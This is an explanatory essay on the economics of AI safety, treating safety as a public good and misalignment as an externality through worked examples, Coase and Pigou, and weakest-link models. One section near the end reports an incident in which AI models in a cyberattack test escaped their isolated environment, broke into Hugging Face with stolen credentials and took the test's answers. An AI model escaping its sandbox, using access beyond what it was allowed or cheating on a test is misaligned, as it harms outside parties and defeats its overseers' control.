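# AI Safety as a Public Good and Misalignment as a Market Failure

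## What economists mean by a public good, an externality and a market failure

AI safety is the research, testing and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, through misuse or because a system pursues aims that nobody chose for it. Private companies build most of the leading systems and decide how much of this work to do. Economists often expect them to do too little, for two reasons. The first is that safety work benefits people who do not pay for it, so the company doing the work receives only part of its value. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, writing that everyone shares the benefits of safety while the costs come out of one company's profits. The second is that when an unsafe system causes damage, some of the people harmed had no say in building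 or using it.

Both reasons describe a market failure, a case in which free exchange does not bring about a change that would make someone better off and no one worse off. A market has not failed in this sense just because it makes a few people very rich or sells things a critic dislikes. To show a failure, one has to identify such a change and explain why it did not happen.

### Four kinds of goods

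Economists classify goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a bowl of rice. It is excludable if its owner can keep out people who have not paid. A householder who installs a light over the street cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it, so street lighting is not excludable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Paul Samuelson used only rivalry in his 1954 definition, and Richard Musgrave introduced excludability in 1959. The two properties give four combinations, and textbooks now usually define a public good as one that is neither rival nor excludable.

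| Kind of good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut people out? | Everyday example | Example among countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | An oil reserve |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in a cinema | A satellite network |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | Fish in open water | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A stable climate |

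Whether a good is public does not depend on who provides it. Governments sell some private goods, such as electricity, and a householder can provide a public good by putting up a street light. A good's place in the table can also change. Anyone with a receiver could listen to an analogue radio broadcast, but digital technology lets broadcasters exclude people who have not subscribed. Land is excludable largely because courts will enforce the owner's right to keep others off it. Samuelson's critics complained that hardly anything governments provide fits his definition exactly, and he agreed. According to *The Economist as Social Physician*, Hammond's history of Samuelson's work on the subject, Samuelson described his public good as one pole and most real cases as blends.

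### How much of a public good is enough

Each shopper buys bread until another loaf is not worth the price, so different shoppers buy different amounts. With a public good, everyone gets the same quantity, whether they wanted more or less, but people value it differently. Economists therefore find total demand for bread by adding up the quantities people want at a given price, whereas for a public good they add up the values people place on a given quantity.

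Samuelson built this into a condition in his 1954 paper *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. Society has the right amount of a public good when

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is the marginal benefit to one person, meaning the value to that person of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost, meaning what that unit costs to produce. If the sum on the left is larger, another unit is worth more to people collectively than it costs. The idea was older than the paper. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, a university lecture, credits Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen with having reached the same condition earlier. For a project that people can only take or leave, the test is simpler still: go ahead if the most that everyone would pay, added together, exceeds the cost.

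Suppose a piece of safety research costs $30 million and anyone can use the result once it exists. There are five frontier developers, which are companies training AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The research is worth $10 million to each of them, because it prevents failures of their own, and $100 million to the rest of the world combined. No developer would buy it alone, because it would pay $30 million for something worth $10 million to it. Together the five value the research at $50 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays $6 million and comes out $4 million ahead, so they would buy it jointly, without considering the $100 million it is worth to everyone else.

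In this instance the omission does no damage, since the five reach the right answer anyway. It matters once the question becomes how much research to buy. Let each further piece cost 30 again but bring half the benefit of the one before:

| Piece of research | Cost | Value to one developer | Value to all five developers | Value to everyone, developers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
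| Second | 30 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Third | 30 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Fourth | 30 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 18.75 |

A developer acting alone buys nothing, and the five acting together buy only one piece. The social optimum, the outcome that a planner who counted everyone's costs and benefits would choose, is three pieces. The market failure in this example is the forgone net gain of 52.5 from the second and third pieces. The planner would not buy a fourth because the added safety would be worth less than it costs.

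Even the joint purchase can fail, because each developer does better by leaving the others to pay. If four developers will go ahead regardless, paying 7.5 each, the fifth gains 10 by staying out and only 4 by joining. If nobody else will pay, joining means spending 30 to gain 10. Either way, it keeps its money. This is free riding, which means enjoying a good that others pay for without contributing to it. If all five reason this way, the research does not happen. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The five can escape it with a contract under which nobody pays unless everybody signs, because a developer that refuses then loses its own gain of 4. Five companies can draw up such a contract, but the billions of people who share the other 100 cannot.

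Real people free ride less than the theory predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard experiment in which ten students each receive €10 and put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. If all give everything, each leaves with €20. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28, so the strictly self-interested choice is to give nothing. Yet total contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the social optimum. They rise when the players can talk face to face and fall, though never to zero, when the game repeats. These results are somewhat reassuring, but contributions still fall well short of the optimum, and companies with shareholders may not behave like students with €10.

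A real planner would also have trouble, because the numbers given in the example would have to be found out, and people have a reason to lie. Someone who expects to pay according to how much she values the good will understate that value and hope that others make up the difference. As Hammond recounts, Samuelson thought that this would prevent both markets and voluntary public finance from reaching the efficient quantity, even though one exists. The efficient quantity can also depend on how income is distributed. In one of Bergstrom's examples, two people share an income, and the efficient quantity rises with the share held by the person who cares more for the public good. Adding up dollar values, as the research example does, implicitly assumes that the distribution of income doesn't affect the efficient quantity.

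### Externalities, and two ways to deal with them

The 100 that the developers ignore is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in its price. Effects that reach outsiders only through changed prices or wages are a separate case. Every public good creates positive externalities, because people who did not pay for it benefit, but positive externalities can also come from things that are not public goods. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, which is a benefit outside the sale of honey, but pollination need not be a public good.

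The classic treatment of externalities is Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou describes cases in which a producer serving a paying customer also helps or harms third parties, and nobody can make the third parties pay for the help or the producer pay for the harm. His examples of unpaid benefits include lighthouses, street lamps, the prevention of factory smoke and scientific research, which he ranked as the most important. His examples of uncharged harms include a factory that spoils a residential district and motor cars that wear out the roads. Because investors compare private costs with private returns, they invest too little in the helpful activities and too much in the harmful ones.

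Pigou proposed that the state pay a bounty on activities that benefit others and tax those that harm them. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Suppose a tonne of output earns a factory £5 and its smoke does £8 of damage to the neighbours. Without a tax, the owner produces it and society is £3 poorer. With a tax of £8, the owner stops. But if the tonne earns £12, the owner pays the tax and keeps producing, smoke included, which is the right result because the output is worth more than the damage. The tax makes the owner internalise the harm, which means bearing it and so taking it into account.

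Pigou thought private contracts could not do the same job, because the people harmed are not parties to the contract. Forty years later Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, asked what would happen if they became parties to one. He began by objecting that economists asked how to restrain the factory from harming its neighbours, even though restraining it harms its owner. He argued that the choice is which harm to allow, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious one.

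Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land, where adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he keeps the third steer only when it brings him more than the $3 he must pay. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it still costs him $3 in forgone payment. The herd ends up the same size under either rule, and the law affects only which of the two men is richer. So where rights are clear and bargaining costs little, the parties can remove the inefficiency themselves, without a tax.

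Coase objected to Pigou's followers prescribing a tax before comparing it with the alternatives. Readers often take his argument as a case for leaving externalities to the market, but he called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and listed the steps a bargain requires: finding the other party, telling them one wishes to deal, negotiating, drawing up the contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. He thought direct regulation might well do better where smoke affects a large number of people. He also warned that governments make costly mistakes and that sometimes doing nothing is best.

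### Why the people at risk cannot bargain with a developer

A company that buys an AI system can bargain over its safety by asking for test results, writing guarantees into the contract or choosing another supplier. But neither of Coase's two conditions holds for a member of the public who might suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that the same system made easier.

First, legislatures and courts have only partly settled whether a developer has a right to release a model that adds a small chance of disaster, or whether the public has a right to prevent the release. Until that is settled, nobody knows who should pay whom.

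Bargaining is also difficult. Say a precaution would cost a developer $100 million and is worth one dollar to each of a billion people. If the developer has the right to go ahead without it, those people would have to pay the developer to be careful, and the payment is itself a public good. One person's dollar makes no visible difference to whether the precaution is taken, and people are protected whether or not they contribute, so too little money is raised even though the precaution is worth ten times its cost. Giving the right to the public instead does not help much, because the developer would then have to buy a billion consents, and any one person could hold out for a large share of the profits. Hardly any members of the public have the technical knowledge and access needed to check that the developer kept its side of the bargain.

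Future generations cannot bargain at all, because they are not here to sign a contract or offer a payment. A developer also cannot compensate people whom its actions prevent from ever existing. A government or a trustee might act for future generations, but that is a political decision made by people now alive, and it is not driven by the self-interest that leads Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser to a deal.

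### Whose goals an AI system serves

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend. Misalignment can arise because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and what a system learns may differ from what they had in mind. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, divide the task of alignment into three steps, any of which can go wrong: working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it. The second step fails, for example, when a man tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning the brother he has listed as "Jonathan", and it rings his boss instead.

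They distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment when its goals fit those of its operator, meaning whoever creates and controls it, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society, counting everyone it affects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a similar division between serving one person's preferences and serving the combined preferences of many.

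Two of Korinek and Balwit's examples show the difference between misalignment with an operator and misalignment with society. In the first, Ted builds a system to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data because he wants fair decisions. The system infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and discriminates anyway. In the second, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It works as he intended, and he leaves it running even after he learns that it is also making politics far more polarised.

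"What society wants" is hard to define because people disagree, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method short of dictatorship turns everyone's rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. Korinek and Balwit rely instead on the parts of a ranking that people widely agree on, such as that saving lives is good. For them, a system is socially aligned if it does not act against those parts. It may still harm some outsiders, provided it weighs the harm properly, as the factory does when it pays its tax and goes on producing.

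Only Mark's kind of failure is clearly an externality. Polarisation harms people outside his dealings with users and advertisers, and Mark, the only person who could change the system, gains by leaving it alone. Better engineering would not help, because a system that followed his wishes more exactly would do the same damage more efficiently. Ted, by contrast, did not get what he wanted, so he has good reason to pay for a repair. To the extent that the loss is his own, it is an ordinary business problem, like a broken machine.

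The applicants Ted wrongly turned away also lost something, however, so his case is not purely private. Korinek and Balwit count such unfair discrimination among the externalities of AI. A failure of alignment with the operator becomes an externality to the extent that others bear the loss. If a fault is certain to cost its operator 10 and bystanders 1,000, the operator will pay at most 10 to repair it, and so will not buy a repair that costs 50.

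## Sorting AI safety into public, club and private goods

AI safety consists of several goods, which belong in different rows of the economists' table. The $30 million of research in the earlier example was a public good because anyone could use the result once it existed. Much of what developers do in the name of safety has narrower benefits. A bank that pays extra for a model that rarely makes mistakes gets most of the benefit itself, and a warning that developers share in confidence helps only the companies that receive it.

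| Component | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner shut people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Shared tests | Hardly | Not after publication | Public |
| Incident reports | No | Only by keeping them confidential | Public or club |
| Reliability a customer pays for | Largely | Yes | Private |
| Public trust in the industry | No, though one company can spoil it | Not easily | Public, among developers |
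| Absence of catastrophe | No | No | Public, worldwide |

One laboratory can use a research method without preventing others from using it. A company can keep the method secret, however, so it becomes a public good only when it is published. Blomquist and colleagues expect most such restrictions to be temporary, because AI researchers usually post their papers and code openly. The computing power and staff time used in the research are private goods. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, adds that basic research has large upfront costs and that much of its value goes to others, which is the usual argument for research grants.

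The same reasoning applies to a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. Regulators, corporate buyers and other researchers can all use the scores without paying whoever wrote the problems. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the shortfall gets worse as models improve, because valid results matter more and the problems must keep getting harder. Benchmarks are also slightly rival. If a developer trains its model on the published questions, the model's high score no longer measures its ability, and the benchmark becomes less useful to everyone else.

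An incident report can be a public good or a club good, depending on who may read it. OpenAI publicly disclosed six safety incidents in September 2026, and any rival could learn from them (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Information shared within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a club good. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, its member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One member's use of this information leaves it available to the others, but companies outside the agreement have no right to it. The Forum also supplies a public good by publishing material on risks and safety practices on its website, according to Meserole's (2026) testimony on its behalf.

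Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a report that explains exactly how someone got past a safeguard also shows other attackers how to do it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that a forum handling such material must restrict who joins and how members use it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, warns that detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers could make their models easier to steal.

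But companies also keep quiet for commercial reasons. A survey in *FLARE-AI* (2026) found little evidence that developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The law does not always require disclosure. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot so that companies and countries could learn from each other's incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

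Reliability in a customer's own use is the easiest component to sell. If a hospital pays a developer to test a model on its records and fix the errors, that service is a private good, because the engineers cannot spend the same hours on another hospital and a hospital that does not pay does not get the service. The improved model itself is closer to a club good, like a film in a cinema, because thousands of subscribers can use it at once. This difference hardly affects the choice of remedy, since the seller can charge in both cases.

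Public trust is a public good among developers. All of them gain when people are willing to use AI, and none can easily be excluded from the industry's reputation. A careless company can benefit from that reputation for years and then ruin it for everyone with one accident. An industry body can turn part of this trust into a club good by certifying its members and refusing to certify others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and it could eventually do this. However, the industry gains from more trust even if its systems don't deserve it, while society gains only if they do.

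The absence of catastrophe fits the definition of a public good best. If nobody releases an engineered plague, everyone escapes it, including people who have never heard of AI. Some writers describe the problem as a commons instead. In the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one participant objected that safety is more like a lighthouse, which any number of ships can use. Another replied that the scarce resource is risky behaviour, since the more risks one person takes, the fewer others can take before the total becomes unacceptable. Both are right, because survival is a public good and the amount of risk society will tolerate is a common-pool good, like fish in open water. The usual remedies differ, since people protect a fishery by limiting the catch but get a lighthouse built by finding someone to pay for it.

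### How the public-good claim spread

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin on a similar scale, is a global public good and that markets may therefore undersupply it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he added that most of the benefit would go to future generations, so even a world government acting for everyone alive would capture only a small part of it.

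Later writers extended the claim from survival to the means of securing it. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2016) asked what it would take for governments to build a superhuman AI safely and for everybody's benefit. He separated solving the technical problem from sharing the gains. Solving the technical problem takes one successful effort, which a single country might find worthwhile. Sharing the gains is harder to arrange because every country that could seize them has to hold back. Wulfsohn expected a serious attempt at the technical problem if governments were in charge and were not racing each other, but AI development in 2026 does not meet either condition.

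The phrase reached a wider audience in September 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part in the Venice meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting's statement, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives "the global nature of these risks" as the reason for recognising AI safety as a global public good. This is a good argument that the absence of catastrophe is a public good, since no country can be excluded from it. But the measures that make catastrophe less likely are not necessarily public goods themselves. For example, a developer can keep a monitoring tool to itself even if the tool protects the whole world.

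### The Oxford Martin and Carnegie report

The fullest treatment is a March 2025 report by Blomquist and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They compared the Venice statement with three other documents from 2024 and found that each used "public good" to describe something different. For the Venice scientists, the term meant technical safeguards and ways to verify them. In the Manhattan Declaration, signed by 21 researchers and policy specialists, it meant scientific understanding of AI. In a Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it meant the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included nearly all of these, along with help for poorer countries.

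Blomquist and colleagues separate the good that people ultimately want, such as safe and controllable systems, from the tools that help provide it. They describe three layers: technical safeguards, knowledge, and institutions such as procedures for responding to incidents. The final good can be public even when a tool is not. For instance, anyone can copy a written procedure, but few specialists know how to carry it out, and a country that employs them leaves fewer for other countries.

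Blomquist and colleagues also explain why countries might provide some of the good without a world government. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for a group in which at least one member gains enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes. The five developers in the earlier example were not such a group, because each valued the $30 million of research at only $10 million. A government that valued it at $40 million would fund it alone, and everyone else would benefit. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might act this way, for example by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests.

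A privileged group still usually provides too little. If the second piece of research is worth half as much as the first, the government values it at $20 million and stops after one, while the social optimum is still at least three. Blomquist and colleagues add that powerful states acting alone may alarm one another and speed up the race.

Blomquist and colleagues see three difficulties with calling safety a global public good. The first is that declaring safety to be everyone's responsibility may make the few companies and states that create most of the risk less accountable. They suggest starting with national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear power, where the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led first to changes in the United States and only later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar way. The comparison is limited because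 those industries could learn from local accidents, whereas the worst AI accidents might not stay local.

Strict safety rules could also be unfair to poorer countries. They could slow these countries' use of a technology whose dangers they did little to create, and over whose development elsewhere they have little say. Climate negotiators answered the same objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but rich ones carry more of the burden. This is compatible with Samuelson's condition, which determines how much of a public good to provide but not who pays for it. Blomquist and colleagues also report a more basic criticism, that talk of market failure limits the state to filling gaps left by companies and distracts from unequal access.

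Safety work and capability, meaning what a system is able to do, often advance together. Some safety measures require advanced AI, and some make AI more powerful. Sharing them with a rival may therefore make the rival's systems both safer and more capable.

### Total effort, best effort and weakest link

Samuelson's theory assumed that everyone's contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. In some cases only the largest contribution counts, and in others only the smallest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains the difference with a city's defences. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the efforts of the individual builders, the protection they get depends on

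- total effort, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, when they all pile stone onto one wall;
- best effort, the largest x, when each builds a separate wall and only the highest matters;
- the weakest link, the smallest x, when each builds one stretch of the same wall and the enemy attacks at the lowest point.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In his scheme, which Wulfsohn reproduces, cutting carbon emissions depends on total effort, deflecting an asteroid on the single best effort, and eradicating a disease on the weakest link. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues list the joint development of safety assessments as total effort. Their best-effort example is a breakthrough in proving that software behaves correctly, and their weakest-link example is basic monitoring wherever anyone builds or uses AI. One piece of software can involve all three. *Decentralisation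 Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) notes that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, the search for flaws on all the testers together, and the overall design on the best architect.

Hirshleifer showed that free riding is worst under best effort and mildest with a weakest link. Under best effort, only the highest wall counts, so a second builder's work is wasted. Everyone waits for someone else to build, and whoever does build considers only their own benefit. With a weakest link, protection depends on the lowest stretch of wall, so nobody else can make up for a builder who slacks, and that builder loses some protection too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found the predicted pattern.

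Hirshleifer's prediction seems to contradict Barrett's view that countries will probably provide a best-effort good such as asteroid defence. Both can hold, depending on how much a single provider has at stake. An asteroid strike would do so much damage to a large country that the country would pay for the whole defence itself, which makes the world a privileged group. A breakthrough in AI safety may not be worth its cost to any single developer, in which case Hirshleifer's prediction applies.

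The good news about weakest links also has limits. Varian found that builders with identical costs and benefits can settle on exactly the right height for the wall, but they can also get stuck at a lower one, since nobody gains by raising their own stretch above the neighbour's. If the builders differ, the one with the least to gain relative to cost sets the height for everybody. Varian's model also counts only the builders' own interests. Frontier developers could match one another's precautions perfectly and still do too little, because those precautions also protect billions of other people.

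Suppose two careful developers each have a 0.99 chance of getting through the year without causing a disaster, and a careless third, the weak link, has a 0.80 chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.784.

| Change | Chance of no disaster in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.784 | 0.30 |
| One careful developer improves to 0.999 | 0.791 | 0.31 |
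| Both careful developers become perfectly safe | 0.800 | 0.33 |
| The careless developer improves to 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.53 |

In the second row, a careful developer removes nine tenths of its own risk, but the yearly chance of disaster barely falls. If the careless developer only halves its risk, the chance falls from about 22% to 12%. This is mostly because the careless developer has more room to improve. An extra percentage point of safety adds 0.98 of a point to the joint chance of safety if it comes from the careless developer, and 0.79 if it comes from a careful one. But a careful developer has only one point left to gain.

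Under a strict weakest-link rule, the careful developers' improvements would be worth nothing. Multiplying the chances gives a milder case, which Cornes (2007) calls a "weaker link" in *Weak Links, Good Shots*. Hirshleifer's strict rule is the extreme case. The arithmetic also depends on the risks being independent. If all three developers used the same faulty safeguard, they might fail together, and one repair would help all of them.

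The same example shows how a best-effort good can depend on a weak link. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that halves the risk at any developer that uses it. The joint chance rises to 0.891 if all three developers adopt it, but is only 0.792 if the careless one does not. One laboratory is enough to discover the method, but most of the benefit depends on the developer least inclined to use it.

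### Safety work that also improves the product

Many safety measures are joint products, meaning that one activity yields both a private and a public benefit. Suppose a training method costs a developer 30. It makes the model more accurate and also harder to misuse, and the reduction in misuse is worth 100 to the public. If the added accuracy brings in 35, the developer will adopt the method without a subsidy. If it brings in only 20, the developer will need a contribution of slightly more than 10. A funder who mistook the method for a pure public good would offer the full 30.

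Private benefits also influence which safety work companies choose. If a second method costs the same 30 but brings in 25, a developer will choose the first, which brings in 35, even if the second is worth 200 to the public, twice as much as the first. The developer can still truthfully report that it has invested in safety.

Blomquist and colleagues try to separate safety work that raises capability from safety work that does not. They count tools for detecting harmful content, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans as largely separable from capability. They count technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising advanced systems as closely tied to it. The distinction is hard to maintain, and evaluation methods appear in both groups, depending on whether they need a sophisticated AI to run them. Blomquist and colleagues also warn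 of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as advances in safety.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, divides spending differently in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website. He contrasts spending on capability, which yields private gains, with spending on safety, whose gains are largely social, and he counts alignment research as safety. If Blomquist and colleagues are right that alignment research also improves capability, companies have more reason to fund it, and to keep the results from rivals, than Leigh's division suggests. The public also has more reason to worry about what else the results make possible.

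### Common sorting errors

The most damaging mistake is to treat everything labeled "safety" as a public good. Public money then funds reliability that customers would have paid for anyway, while developers neglect the safety work that nobody buys. The opposite mistake is to assume that the market will supply all AI safety because it supplies some. A hospital will pay for a model that reads its records correctly, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards against a stranger using the same model to help design a plague.

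Confusing club goods with public goods can lead to two opposite mistakes. A government that forces developers to publish every vulnerability in detail helps attackers. If it instead treats an industry's private sharing scheme as provision for everyone, smaller developers and the public may never learn what the members know, and the members will decide how much to share by considering only their own benefits. One answer is to publish the general lesson and restrict the details, for which Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure.

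People also use "public good" to mean anything that is good for the public. The Manhattan Declaration, for example, aims to promote AI itself as a global public good. However useful a commercial AI system is, it is not a public good in the economist's sense, because the company can cut off users who do not pay. The looser meaning is a poor guide to policy because it gives no reason to expect a market to undersupply something.

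Finally, a remedy can be designed for the wrong kind of contribution. Giving the most careful developer more money for precautions does little when the danger comes from the most careless one, which needs a minimum standard or help in meeting it. Spreading a research budget across every country wastes money if one well-funded team could solve the problem for all of them. The best legal rule can also depend on the kind of contribution. In Varian's total-effort model, it is enough to make the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost pay for the others' losses. With a weakest link, making parties pay whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right level of care, so a court has to set a standard and penalise whoever falls below it.

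## Measuring the gap between private and social incentives

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test that led to the break-in. According to OpenAI (2026), it was measuring how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could carry out cyberattacks, and had loosened the safeguards that normally make them refuse. OpenAI meant the models to stay inside an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages and reached the internet through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database.

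Hugging Face had to do much of the clean-up. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, bringing in outside forensic specialists and having staff respond around the clock. The company also advised users to change their access tokens and check their accounts. This takes each user little effort, but the platform had 18 million individual users by September, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026). The models also got into accounts on four other online services, where OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of wider damage.

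The breach also imposed costs on OpenAI. By early August, the company had spent 3 million hours of computing time investigating it. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued this time at $4 million to $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. OpenAI also slowed its research to improve security, and Forlini expects its handling of the breach to affect its share price when it goes public.

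Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared later that month. Delangue wanted the computing power to help his company's users build cyber defences, so the sum does not measure the damage. Two lawsuits could make OpenAI pay more. In September an advocacy group accused it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). In November California asked a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every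 major AI laboratory has identified.

Without a total for Hugging Face's costs, nobody can say what share of the damage OpenAI bore. OpenAI's share may have been more than half, because a company that needs its customers' trust has strong reasons to investigate and repair. A developer would probably bear a much smaller share of the damage from a catastrophe, because that damage could exceed everything the developer owns.

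### How a developer weighs a precaution

A developer deciding whether to buy a precaution compares its cost with the loss it expects to avoid. If the precaution cuts the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would cost society L, and the developer would bear a share s of that cost, then

- the precaution is worth Δp × s × L to the developer;
- it is worth Δp × L to society, developer included.

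Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, of which the developer would lose $1 trillion. A precaution that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to the developer and $100 billion to society. If it costs $5 billion, the developer will not buy it, although it is worth twenty times its price to society.

The ratio between the two values is 1/s, or 100 in this example, and does not depend on the probability of catastrophe. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore agree on how far the developer's incentives fall short. Assuming that the developer would lose $1 trillion is also generous, since courts cannot collect more than a company has.

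Precautions usually get more expensive as the cheap ones run out, so a hundredfold gap in incentives can produce a much smaller gap in safety. Suppose the developer's system starts with a 2% risk of catastrophe. The first cut of 0.1 percentage points costs $0.6 billion, and each further cut costs twice as much as the one before. The developer buys only the first, leaving a risk of 1.9%. A planner buys eight, the last for $76.8 billion, leaving a risk of 1.2%. The planner doesn't buy a ninth because it would cost about $154 billion and be worth only $100 billion.

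### Jones's estimate of what safety is worth

The example assumes the size of the loss. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, economist Charles Jones (2025) derives the value of safety from what people will pay to stay alive. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, comes from people's choices about small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

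By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. But because the payment protects decades of remaining life, Jones spreads it over the years before the danger arrives. He concludes that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be justified if the danger is 10 to 20 years away.

Jones checks this against Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. People cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Jones admits the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount to give up. The incentives also differ, because someone who stayed at home during the pandemic gave up income partly to protect herself,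 whereas hardly anyone can lower her own risk from AI by spending less.

The best level of spending depends on how much safety money can buy, which might not be much, as well as on willingness to pay. Jones therefore builds a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

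The first dollar of this spending yields about $3 of benefit. After allowing for the ten-year wait, the lives at stake are worth about 120 years of average consumption. One per cent of that is 1.2 years' worth, and spending can save half of it, or 0.6. A year's GDP would save half of this amount, and each percentage point of GDP spent yearly adds up over ten years, so the return on the first dollar is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Returns then fall as the easier reductions run out and people have less left to consume.

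The best spending rate depends a lot on the assumptions. Halving either the risk or the value of a life lowers it to 8.3%, while counting as many future people as are alive today raises it to 29.5%. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the first dollar would return 60 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1%.

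To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from a range for each assumption.

| Assumptions | Runs in which the best spending is at least 1% of GDP a year | Runs in which it is zero | Average best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0% to 2%, future generations ignored | 65% | 33% | 8.1% of GDP |
| The same risk, with modest concern for future generations | 84% | 15% | 18.4% of GDP |
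| Risk of 0% to 10%, future generations ignored | 87% | 13% | 20.7% of GDP |

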